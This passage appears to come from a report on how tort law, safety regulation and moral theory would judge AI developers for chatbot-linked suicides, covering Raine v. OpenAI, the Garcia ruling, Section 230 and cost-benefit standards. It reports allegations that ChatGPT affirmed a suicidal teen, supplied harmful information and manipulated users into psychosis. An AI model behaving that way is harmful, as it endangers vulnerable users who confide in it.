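A product with a sound design can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a known or knowable danger that users would not recognise. Under the Hand formula, a maker should give almost any warning that prevents some harm, because warnings cost little. But a maker cannot normally substitute a warning for a reasonable safer design, because some users will not read the warning or be able to act on it. This limit is important for a product used by people in crisis.

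A claimant must usually also show that a warning would have changed what happened. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Charbel Habib, who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, says his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. Such a claim is more plausible for a clear warning that a family reads before a child starts using a chatbot than for a notice that appears after the child has come to depend on it.

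### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death at age 16 (*Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). Their claims are defective design and failure to warn, each in both strict liability and negligence, along with wrongful death and unfair business practices. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to treat it as his closest confidant, and received encouragement and harmful information from it when he talked about suicide.

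The Raines blame design choices in GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. These include a memory that stored personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy, a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt, and replies that prolonged the conversation. They also allege that OpenAI compressed its safety testing and overrode recommendations to delay the launch. If they prove this, the burden side of the Hand formula would include the cost of launching later, which a jury might consider small beside the risk. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says that it directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The referrals are relevant to breach but do not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT also supplied harmful information between them.

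The Raines also allege that ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, with a tool that OpenAI did not apply to self-harm. This allegation could help them under several of the tests. If OpenAI had already built the necessary tool, the burden of using it more widely was low. The tool would also be a reasonable alternative design. And like the radios in The T.J. Hooper, it was available whether or not other companies used it for this purpose.

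The comparison is strongest for explicit requests for dangerous instructions. A system can recognise and refuse these in much the same way as requests for lyrics, and the user loses little from a refusal. The comparison is weaker for the rest of a conversation about suicide. Someone may be describing a past crisis, and a chatbot that ends the conversation may abandon a person who is talking to nobody else. Most of the burden of ending such conversations would be false alarms and lost support, which OpenAI's existing software does not reduce. The allegation therefore supports a duty to refuse certain requests better than it supports a duty to end every conversation that mentions suicide.

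The Raines' consumer-expectations claim is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, says it is unclear whether courts will accept such claims, because they have typically regarded software as a service. The failure-to-warn claims depend on what OpenAI knew or could have known before Adam died in April 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI said publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but the statement does not show when the company learned this.

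### The Garcia order

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the best-known ruling on these questions, in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Garcia's 14-year-old son had died after using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She sued the app's developer, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company over his death, and they asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the order decided whether Garcia had described valid legal claims, not whether the app was defective or caused the death.

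Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that this was the only claim dismissed. The product liability and negligence claims against the developer went ahead. Claims against Google also went ahead because Garcia had alleged enough involvement to support the theory that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

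The developer argued that strict product liability does not cover software because software is not a tangible good. In a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Conway distinguished between the app's content and its design. Garcia complained partly about what the characters said, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) note that a federal court in California reasoned similarly in 2023 about some functions of social media platforms.

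Separating design from content is harder for a chatbot than for a social media platform. An age check or a missing parental control is plainly part of the design. A tendency to agree with users also results from how the developer trained the model, but users encounter it only as words. GPT-4o's affirming manner, which the Raines complain about, could count as either design or content under Conway's distinction.

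### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants in Garcia also relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through awards of damages. Courts have used it to dismiss suits that blamed songs, films and games for deaths. In the related case of Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict product liability to a guide to wild mushrooms after two readers who relied on it fell gravely ill. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product.

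Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to WUFT (2025). She thought the defendants had compared chatbots with other media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. She left the question open, so Courthouse News overstated her decision when it reported that she had ruled that language models are not speech. She also allowed the developer to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output.

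The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds the order's discussion of speech odd, and points out that if the defendants do not claim to be publishers, their own role under the First Amendment is unclear. The free-speech organisation FIRE, in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, describes Conway's First Amendment analysis as cursory. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

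If courts eventually treat chatbot output as protected speech, developers could have a stronger defence against claims over measure 1, retraining the model, than over measures 2 and 3, alerts to a trusted contact and age checks. That would be perverse, because retraining is the cheapest and most effective measure in the worked example. Retraining changes what a model says, so a claim that a developer should have retrained it comes close to a claim about content. Alerts and age checks are functions of the service, which a court could require without judging any words. The defence may not go that far, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech. In 1997, for instance, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers.

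OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a federal suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the claimant, whose husband died in the attack, denies that the defence applies. Judges may well put off deciding such questions until they have evidence about how the systems work. A Delaware judge did so in July 2026 in Starbuck v. Google, a dispute over a chatbot's alleged bias, according to Claims Journal (2026).

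A separate defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many suits over their users' posts. The defence is difficult to use for a chatbot's reply because the developer built the model that composed it, though the developer could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and was answering a user's prompt.

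Recent decisions mostly weigh against immunity under Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter describe Bouck v. Meta, a March 2026 ruling by a federal court in California, which suggests that a platform may be liable for advertising content that its own generative AI tools produce. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that courts in early generative AI cases have assessed claims about system design without discussing Section 230, though this is weaker evidence against immunity than a ruling would be. No appeals court has decided whether Section 230 applies to claims that a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

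### The cases now pending

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. It began in February 2026 with twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says the original suits concerned GPT-4o and came from several counties. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and the shared legal questions, but each claimant still has to prove their own case.

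The proceeding had about two dozen suits in July, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the claimants in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 suits, the San Francisco Focal reported. Swift expected the litigation to last for years, and none of the coordinated cases had gone to trial by early December.

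OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families reply that choosing to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a design defect. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would remove the consumer-expectations test and the shifted burden of proof under Barker, but the negligence claims would remain. Being classed as a service would not necessarily make claims easier to defend. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit by the insurer Nippon Life that treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service and accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), some courts seem to care less about the label than about whether the alleged fault resembles things that product law already examines, such as warnings and default settings.

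At least one wrongful-death suit is proceeding separately in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit, which links ChatGPT to two deaths, because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, although each is in its own state's courts. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite, among other things, the age rating OpenAI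 gave its app and safeguards that users can easily get around. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

These consumer-protection claims mainly concern whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, so the Hand formula, which tests for negligence, does not decide them. Suppose the developer in the worked example adopts measure 1 and stops. It has taken reasonable care under the Hand formula. But if it then advertises the chatbot as safe for children, knowing that some of the 12 remaining deaths will be children's, it may still have deceived their parents. It could avoid this by describing the remaining risk honestly, even if it prevented no further deaths.

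### Negligence or stricter liability

Scholars disagree about which of these bodies of law should govern AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, though most of the literature prefers other rules. He cites Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil, for example, as advocates of strict liability for harms from advanced AI. Part of his argument is that product liability, which was developed for things that companies sell to consumers, fits poorly when a developer tests a model internally, stores it insecurely or releases it for anyone to download. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, a stage at which there may be no product on the market. Negligence law can cover all of this conduct because it applies to any activity that creates a risk of injury.

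Ramakrishnan also argues that product liability distorts the analysis by separating products from procedures and by concentrating on consumers' interests. The first problem appears in the worked example, where retraining changes the product but human review is work that staff do after release. It is awkward to call the absence of that review a defect in the chatbot's design, whereas a negligence court can treat both retraining and review as precautions.

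Another argument against strict liability is that it can close a service whose benefits exceed its harms, because the developer does not capture all of the benefits. Suppose, changing the worked example, that companion chat for under-18s earned the developer only $40 million a year, was worth another $100 million to its users, and still contributed to four deaths a year, valued at $52 million. Under strict liability the developer would pay more in damages than it earned, and would shut the service down. A court applying the Hand formula would count the full $140 million of lost value and would not require the closure. Defenders of strict liability can reply that the developer could capture more of the benefit by charging more, but this is difficult for a service that many people use for free.

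Supporters of strict liability argue that negligence is hard to prove. A claimant has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is difficult for an outsider when even the developers do not fully understand the system. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to do this. The developer pays for the harm its system causes and, since it knows the system best, works out for itself which precautions are worthwhile. Strict liability also makes the developer consider how widely to offer a risky service, whereas courts in negligence cases mostly examine how carefully it runs the service.

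Fairness is another argument for strict liability. Under negligence, the developer that has taken measure 1 pays nothing for the 12 deaths that remain, and the families bear the loss. Under strict liability, it would pay $156 million a year if damages matched the $13 million value of a life. It would still not take measure 2, which would cost $100 million and reduce its payments by only $65 million. In this example, strict liability changes who bears the cost of the remaining deaths but not which precautions the developer takes. If juries awarded more than $20 million per death, measure 2 would pay for itself and the developer would have a financial reason to take it.

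Ramakrishnan tries to solve the problem of proof within negligence law. Product liability already has a *malfunction doctrine*, which lets a jury infer a defect in cases such as when a new car's brakes fail for no apparent reason. He proposes a similar rule for AI. A claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. Encouraging someone's suicide is a crime in California, so the rule would probably cover the Raines' allegations. He would also extend the duty of care to emotional and economic injuries that models cause by behaving like serious human wrongdoers. This could help claimants such as Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege in suits announced by Tech Justice Law (2026) that months of manipulation by ChatGPT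 left them with psychosis.

With these changes, negligence would look much more like the rules Ramakrishnan rejects. His argument from coverage is also weakest for chatbot suicides, because the chatbot is already on the market and the person harmed is usually its user, the situation product liability was designed for. It is stronger for harms to people other than users and for models companies never sell. For the families in San Francisco, the practical advantage of product liability is that Barker would require OpenAI to justify its design, using evidence it already holds.

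## Standards stricter than cost-benefit: practicable, feasible and safe

Under the Hand formula, the developer in the worked example may stop after measure 1, with 12 deaths a year remaining. Laws on workplaces, food and pollution often require more. Some let a company refuse a precaution only if its cost far exceeds its benefit, and under others cost is irrelevant.

### Three levels of precaution

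*Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) distinguishes three levels of precaution in American law. *Cost-justified* precaution, the level set by the Hand formula, continues until the next step would cost more than it saves. *Feasible* precaution continues until a further step would cripple the activity that creates the risk. *Safe* precaution continues until no significant risk of grave injury remains, whatever the cost.

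The main example of the feasible standard is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. In 1981 the US Supreme Court considered OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. About 35,000 current and former cotton workers had the most severe form. OSHA had set a general limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It knew that some workers would still fall ill, but it judged that the industry lacked the technology to reach 100. It allowed up to 750 in weaving, because mills could not get lower even with massive spending. The Court upheld the limits without asking whether their benefits exceeded their costs. It reasoned that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except whether protection was achievable.

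One court upheld an emissions limit for coke ovens as achievable even though the most modern plant in operation met it only a third of the time. A standard can also be feasible even if it bankrupts a few lagging companies, as long as the industry survives. OSHA usually treats a rule as affordable if it costs an industry less than 1% of its revenue, and looks more closely at profits if it costs more. OSHA rejected one limit for electroplating that would have cost only 2.7% of revenue but 65% of profits.

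The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires pesticide residues in food to be safe. There must be a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure, with an extra margin of safety for infants and children, and the cost to farmers is irrelevant. A safe standard can still allow some risk. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators aim to bring the most exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk from some pollutants below one in a million. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court held that OSHA must find a significant risk before it regulates, because people accept some danger whenever they drive a car.

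Keating also finds the safe standard in some product liability cases. In Green v. Smith & Nephew, a hospital worker in Wisconsin developed a severe latex allergy from protective gloves. Doctors did not know of the allergy when she became sensitive to latex, so a claim under the risk-utility test would probably have failed. She won under the consumer-expectations test because people do not expect protective gloves to make them seriously ill.

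### Gross disproportion in British law

British law has a standard that usually falls between cost-justified and feasible. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces the Act, takes the meaning of this phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner could omit the precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

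Unlike the Hand formula, this test can require a precaution that costs more than it saves, and it makes the company prove that the cost is excessive. Lord Justice Tucker added in the same case that cost counts for less as the risk grows. HSE infers that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk. It also refuses to consider whether a particular company can afford a precaution, so a struggling start-up must meet the same standard as a rich competitor.

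No court has said how far a precaution's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula either, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures given to a public inquiry in 1987. Under those figures, a precaution may cost up to twice its benefit and still be required where the risk to the public is low, up to three times for risks to workers, and up to ten times where the risk to the public is high.

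These ratios have less legal support than their long use suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, a trade magazine article, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and was decided 25 years before the Act. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, a later case under the Act, Lord Jauncey confirmed that the likelihood of the risk must be weighed against the cost of eliminating it, but this does not settle how far one must outweigh the other. HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on the subject.

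HSE combines the test with limits on the risk to any one person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands:

- A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is *unacceptable* whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases.
- A risk between that limit and 1 in a million is *tolerable* if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.
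- A risk below 1 in a million is *broadly acceptable*, and HSE does not usually press for more, although the company must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

These figures are guidelines, and HSE says that it still relies on the framework.

### How far each standard takes the developer

In the worked example, measure 2 (human review and alerts) costs 1.5 times what it saves, which is within even the lowest of HSE's ratios. Measure 3 (ending companion chat for under-18s) costs 9.6 times what it saves, so it would be required only if the risk were high enough to justify a ratio of almost ten. The British test therefore probably requires measure 2 but not measure 3.

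| Standard | The developer may stop when | Measures required | Deaths remaining per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-justified | the next measure costs more than it saves | 1 | 12 |
| Reasonably practicable | the next measure costs grossly more than it saves | 1 and probably 2 | 7 |
| Feasible | the next measure would cripple the activity | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Safe | no significant risk of grave injury remains | 1, 2 and 3, and possibly withdrawal | 3, or none if withdrawn |

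The British result depends on using an American value for a life. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million per death prevented, far below the example's $13 million even after adjusting for inflation. At $4 million a life, measure 2 would cost five times what it saves, and HSE would not require it under its lower ratios. A country with a stricter test can therefore require less in practice if it values a life at less.

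The result also depends on what the developer has already done, because HSE compares each option with the present situation. For a developer that has done nothing, all three measures together cost $610 million and save lives worth $221 million, a ratio of 2.8. For a developer that has already adopted the first two, measure 3 is judged alone, and its ratio is 9.6. If the permitted ratio is three, the developer that has done nothing must adopt measure 3, but the one that has already adopted the other two need not. Judging each measure separately, as with the Hand formula, avoids this odd result.

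Under the feasible standard, the developer's own costs for all three measures are $510 million a year, or 5.1% of its revenue. That is well above OSHA's 1% guide, so whether the measures are feasible depends on the developer's profits, which the example does not specify. With a profit of $2 billion, the measures would take about a quarter of it, and the business would survive. With a profit of $600 million, they would take 85%, a larger share than OSHA thought electroplaters could bear. The test is hard to apply to an AI company that makes losses while it expands, because almost any cost could look unaffordable.

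A more basic difficulty is deciding which activity must be able to continue. If the activity is running a chatbot, measure 3 removes one feature and is feasible. If it is offering companion chat to teenagers, measure 3 ends the activity, so the feasible standard cannot require it. A developer will prefer the narrower description. Keating's defence of the feasible standard supports the broader one, because that defence concerns major productive activities, such as refining petroleum, that a society cannot realistically do without.

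The feasible standard can even be more lenient than the Hand formula. Keating (2003) notes in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* that this happens when an activity's harms outweigh its benefits. Suppose a companion app is worth $30 million a year in total to its users and maker but contributes to deaths valued at $52 million a year, and no precaution short of closure would help. A cost-benefit test would require closing the app, while the feasible standard would allow it to keep running.

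### Who is counted

Whether the three remaining deaths are a significant risk depends on how many people share that risk. Even before any mitigation, the average user's risk of 1 in 5 million a year is within HSE's broadly acceptable band. But if all 20 deaths occur among 2 million users at acute risk of suicide, those users' risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the band's upper limit. After all three measures, it would be about 1 in 670,000, still slightly above the limit.

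HSE's method supports counting the smaller group. HSE assesses the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard, and defines several if some groups are more vulnerable than others. Its 2001 document gives the example of domestic gas, where the average risk of death across Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year. HSE still took firm action, because some landlords were skipping safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk.

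Averaging the risk over everyone would also let a developer look safer by growing. If it gained another 100 million users who only wanted help with spreadsheets, the average risk would halve, although nobody would be safer.

The limits also cover different periods, one year for HSE's and a lifetime for the Clean Air Act's one in a million. A person who used the chatbot for 50 years at the average risk of 1 in 5 million a year would face a total risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the Clean Air Act's threshold. A risk that is negligible under HSE's limits can therefore be significant under the Clean Air Act.

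Precautions may also cost less when risk is concentrated. HSE advises companies to check whether a measure that costs too much across a whole system is reasonably practicable in the places where the risk is highest. A developer could likewise reserve human review for accounts with repeated warning signs. If that cost $40 million and still prevented four of the five deaths, the lives saved would be valued at $52 million, so even the Hand formula would require the review.

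### The fairness argument for going further

Keating begins his case for the stricter standards by distinguishing losses that money can repair from losses that it cannot. In Vincent v. Lake Erie, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged the dock. Staying was efficient because the ship would almost certainly have been lost otherwise. It was also fair, because the shipowner could pay for the damage afterwards. Nobody can compensate a person who has died, so the terms on which a company imposes a deadly risk have to be fair beforehand.

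Keating argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot ensure this because it treats a population as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept a danger for their own benefit, but when one person dies and others benefit, the benefits do nothing for the person who died. Keating instead compares the claims on each side by asking how badly each person's life would go. Slightly more expensive vegetables are not comparable to a fatal disease, however many shoppers pay the higher price. Keating therefore holds that a company may impose a significant risk of grave injury only if removing the risk would burden someone to a comparable degree. This reasoning is close to contractualism, the moral theory on which an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject the principles that permit it.

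The choice between safe and feasible follows from the same idea. A rich country can insist on safety because it loses only some wealth by limiting pesticides, but in a poor country the same limits might cause malnutrition, a comparable harm. Closing the cotton or petroleum industry would also do comparable harm to workers who need the jobs and everyone who depends on the products, so the law requires these industries to do only what is feasible.

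In the worked example, the argument supports measure 2 more strongly than measure 3. Measure 2 costs one dollar per user per year, which is trivial compared with a death. Much of the cost of measure 3 also falls on shareholders or is divided into small amounts among many people, but the excluded teenagers lose the service. Most of them lose a source of entertainment, though for a few who have nobody else to talk to, the loss might be serious enough to count as comparable.

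### Objections and replies

Economists object that the stricter standards leave people worse off. If every user ran the same risk, measure 2 would give each of them 65 cents of benefit for every dollar spent, and they would rather keep the dollar. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that society should take only efficient precautions and share out the money saved. Keating replies that redistribution cannot reach the people who have died. That is true, but it does not answer the objection that everyone might have preferred the cheaper arrangement before anyone died.

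A better answer is that users do not all run the same risk. If the five deaths that measure 2 prevents would all occur among the 2 million people at acute risk, each of those people pays one dollar for a reduction in risk worth $32.50. The other 98 million users pay a dollar and gain nothing. The two groups' interests therefore conflict, and the fairness argument is about such conflicts. It has much less force against a risk that everyone shares equally.

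Another objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. Measure 2 costs $20 million per death prevented. If another programme could prevent deaths for $1.25 million each, as measure 1 does, the same $100 million would prevent 80 deaths instead of five. Guido Calabresi, a leading scholar of accident law, has repeatedly raised this objection. Keating replies that the reasoning leads to absurd policies. A statistician once suggested that governments should set up dating services before regulating diet drinks, because being unmarried shortens men's lives by more than smoking does. Keating also argues, following the philosopher Annette Baier, that a more efficient use for the money almost always exists, so a government that followed this logic would keep putting off rescues it could carry out now.

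Neither reply is decisive, since a strange recommendation may still save lives, and a government can stop searching once it has found a good programme. The objection has a more practical weakness when a company makes it, because a developer that skips measure 2 will probably not give the $100 million to a hospital. On railway safety, HSE similarly leaves the government to decide whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service, and does not weigh that question when it considers what a railway operator should do. The objection does succeed within a developer's own safety budget. If spending $100 million on better detection would prevent more deaths than spending it on human review, the developer should improve detection first.

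If a measure shifts the same hazard on to other people, HSE treats the added risk to them as a reduction in the measure's benefit. Measure 3 might do this, because some of the excluded teenagers would switch to companion apps with weaker safeguards. If two of them died as a result, the measure would prevent two deaths instead of four, at $250 million per death prevented.

The stricter standards also depend on the word "significant", which Keating admits is underspecified. He says a risk's significance depends on how grave the injury is and how much the risk stands out against the other risks of the activity. An exploding fuel tank is a more significant risk in a family car than on a motorcycle, even if it is more likely on the motorcycle, because motorcyclists already accept many other dangers. For chatbots, this reasoning could support either conclusion. Users at acute risk of suicide are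 already in great danger, so the chatbot's contribution might seem minor. But Keating also suggests that people may tolerate only a tiny added risk of cancer because the existing risk is so alarming, and the same could be said of suicide.

Cost-benefit analysis has a similar weakness, since official values of a life vary widely. But the safe standard has a further problem, because it requires nothing below its threshold, even if a precaution is cheap. If a regulator averaged the risk over all users and found it insignificant, the developer could skip measure 1, which prevents eight deaths for $10 million. The strictest standard would then demand less than the Hand formula. HSE avoids this by requiring reasonably practicable precautions even when a risk is broadly acceptable.

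### Where AI laws fall on this scale

Laws on chatbots and AI do not follow any one of these standards. California requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. Since November 2025, New York has required "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, along with a referral to crisis services. These laws are separate from the two states' rules on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

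California's rule prescribes a particular precaution, while New York's wording resembles a reasonable-care standard. Measure 1 would probably satisfy both, and neither requires a developer to keep reducing the remaining risk. The laws add little to existing practice, since chatbots now routinely make such referrals. Peart and colleagues criticise both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A chatbot could comply and still miss the gradual signs of distress in the Oxford tests.

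The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more demanding on paper. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and to ensure that the residual risk is "acceptable". The first requirement resembles the technological half of OSHA's test. The second limits the remaining risk, as the safe standard does, but the article gives no figure for that limit. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. They would not cover most chatbots anyway, since a general assistant does not become high-risk merely because people confide in it. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban has applied since February 2025 and contains no cost test, but it targets exploitation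 rather than a failure to detect distress.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs who pays for harm rather than what a developer must do to prevent it. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, while American courts are still divided over whether software is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect", so a developer could be liable even if every further precaution would have cost more than it saved. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". That could include psychosis caused by a chatbot, but not distress that falls short of a recognised condition.

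The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to take "proportionate" measures against illegal content and content that is harmful to children, including material that encourages suicide. According to Peart and colleagues, general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the Act's definitions. If Parliament extends the Act to cover them, chatbot developers will face a different test from British factories, because what is proportionate depends partly on a provider's size and capacity, which HSE disregards when it decides what is reasonably practicable. The developer of a small companion app could therefore have a weaker duty to its users than the developer of a large one, even if the small app's users were in greater danger.

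## What moral theories ask of someone who imposes a risk

Under the legal standards compared so far, the developer in the worked example could stop at 12, seven or three deaths a year, depending on the standard. Moral theories differ about as widely. Consequentialists judge conduct by its total effect on everyone. Contractualists ask whether the developer could justify its conduct to each person separately. Rights theorists start from each person's claim against others who would endanger them.

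| Theory | Criterion | Measures required in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Take every measure whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs, counting everyone | 1, and also 2 if the losses of bereaved relatives are large enough |
| Ex ante contractualism | Compare the strongest individual complaint on each side, judged by people's prospects beforehand | 1 if all users share the risk equally; 1, 2 and possibly 3 if a small group bears it |
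| Ex post contractualism | Compare the strongest individual complaint on each side, judged by what happens to people | 1, 2 and 3, and possibly withdrawal |
| Rights-based views | Impose a serious risk only on people who agree to it or gain enough from it | 1 and 2, and probably 3 |

### Consequentialism

Given the figures in the worked example, a consequentialist would require measure 1 (retraining and crisis referral), but not measure 2 (human review and alerts) or measure 3 (ending companion chat for under-18s). The Hand formula gives the same result because it also adds up gains and losses across people. The two tests can differ when the consequentialist counts effects that a company or a court would leave out, or leaves out costs that a company would include.

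Lost profit is one such cost. Under measure 3, the developer loses $400 million. If families would spend that money elsewhere, a consequentialist would count little more than the $100 million that excluded users lose. That is still nearly twice the $52 million value of the lives saved, so measure 3 fails, but by much less than before.

The value of a statistical life also largely leaves out the grief of parents and friends, because it reflects what people would pay to reduce their own risk. Measure 2 costs $20 million per death prevented, which is $7 million more than the value of a life in the example. If each death also caused the bereaved a loss worth more than $7 million, a consequentialist would require measure 2. They would require measure 3 only if that loss were more than $12 million per death, even leaving aside the lost revenue.

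A consequentialist must also ask how the money would otherwise be used. The Hand formula allows a developer that skips measure 2 to pay the $100 million to its shareholders. A consequentialist would object if the money could do more good elsewhere. They might object even if the only alternative were dividends, because a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Human review would do more good than dividends if a dollar benefited shareholders less than 65 cents would benefit an average user. Taken strictly, this reasoning could require a company to give away most of its profits, much more than people usually think a company owes.

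A more serious objection is that comparing total costs and benefits leaves out who gains and who loses. Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, imagines a city of five million people building a bridge with 2,000 workers, none of whom live there. Safety netting would cost $10 million and prevent one of two expected deaths. If a life is worth $5 million, the netting costs twice the value of the life it saves. But it would cost each resident only $2 and cut each worker's risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a benefit worth $2,500 per worker. Waisman expects many people to think that the city should buy the netting. Assigning a higher value to life does not remove the conflict, because it returns with a more expensive net and a larger city.

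The philosopher John Rawls made this objection in general form when he wrote that utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Measure 2 resembles the netting if all the deaths it prevents would occur among the 2 million users at acute risk of suicide. Each of those users would then gain $32.50 worth of safety for a dollar.

### Contractualism and the individual complaint

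T. M. Scanlon, who introduced contractualism in 1982, holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens them more than some alternative would burden anyone else. A contractualist therefore compares the strongest individual complaint on each side, without adding complaints together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of choosing between curing Ann's terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist cures Ann however many other people there are, because none of them would suffer more than a mild headache.

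The comparison is harder when nobody knows who will suffer the harm. Johann Frick, whose work Rüger discusses, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will probably die.

Ex ante contractualists such as Frick judge each child's complaint by the child's prospects before vaccination, and choose vaccine 2. Rüger illustrates the reasoning by scoring a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Each child then has an expected score of 8 with vaccine 1 and 9.99 with vaccine 2. Whichever children die, the doctors can say they did what was best for each child on the evidence they had. Ex post contractualists compare what actually happens to the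 children. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists must apparently choose vaccine 1.

The two versions also differ on measure 2. If all 100 million users share the risk equally, none of them has reason to pay a dollar for 65 cents of benefit, so under ex ante contractualism the developer may stop after measure 1.

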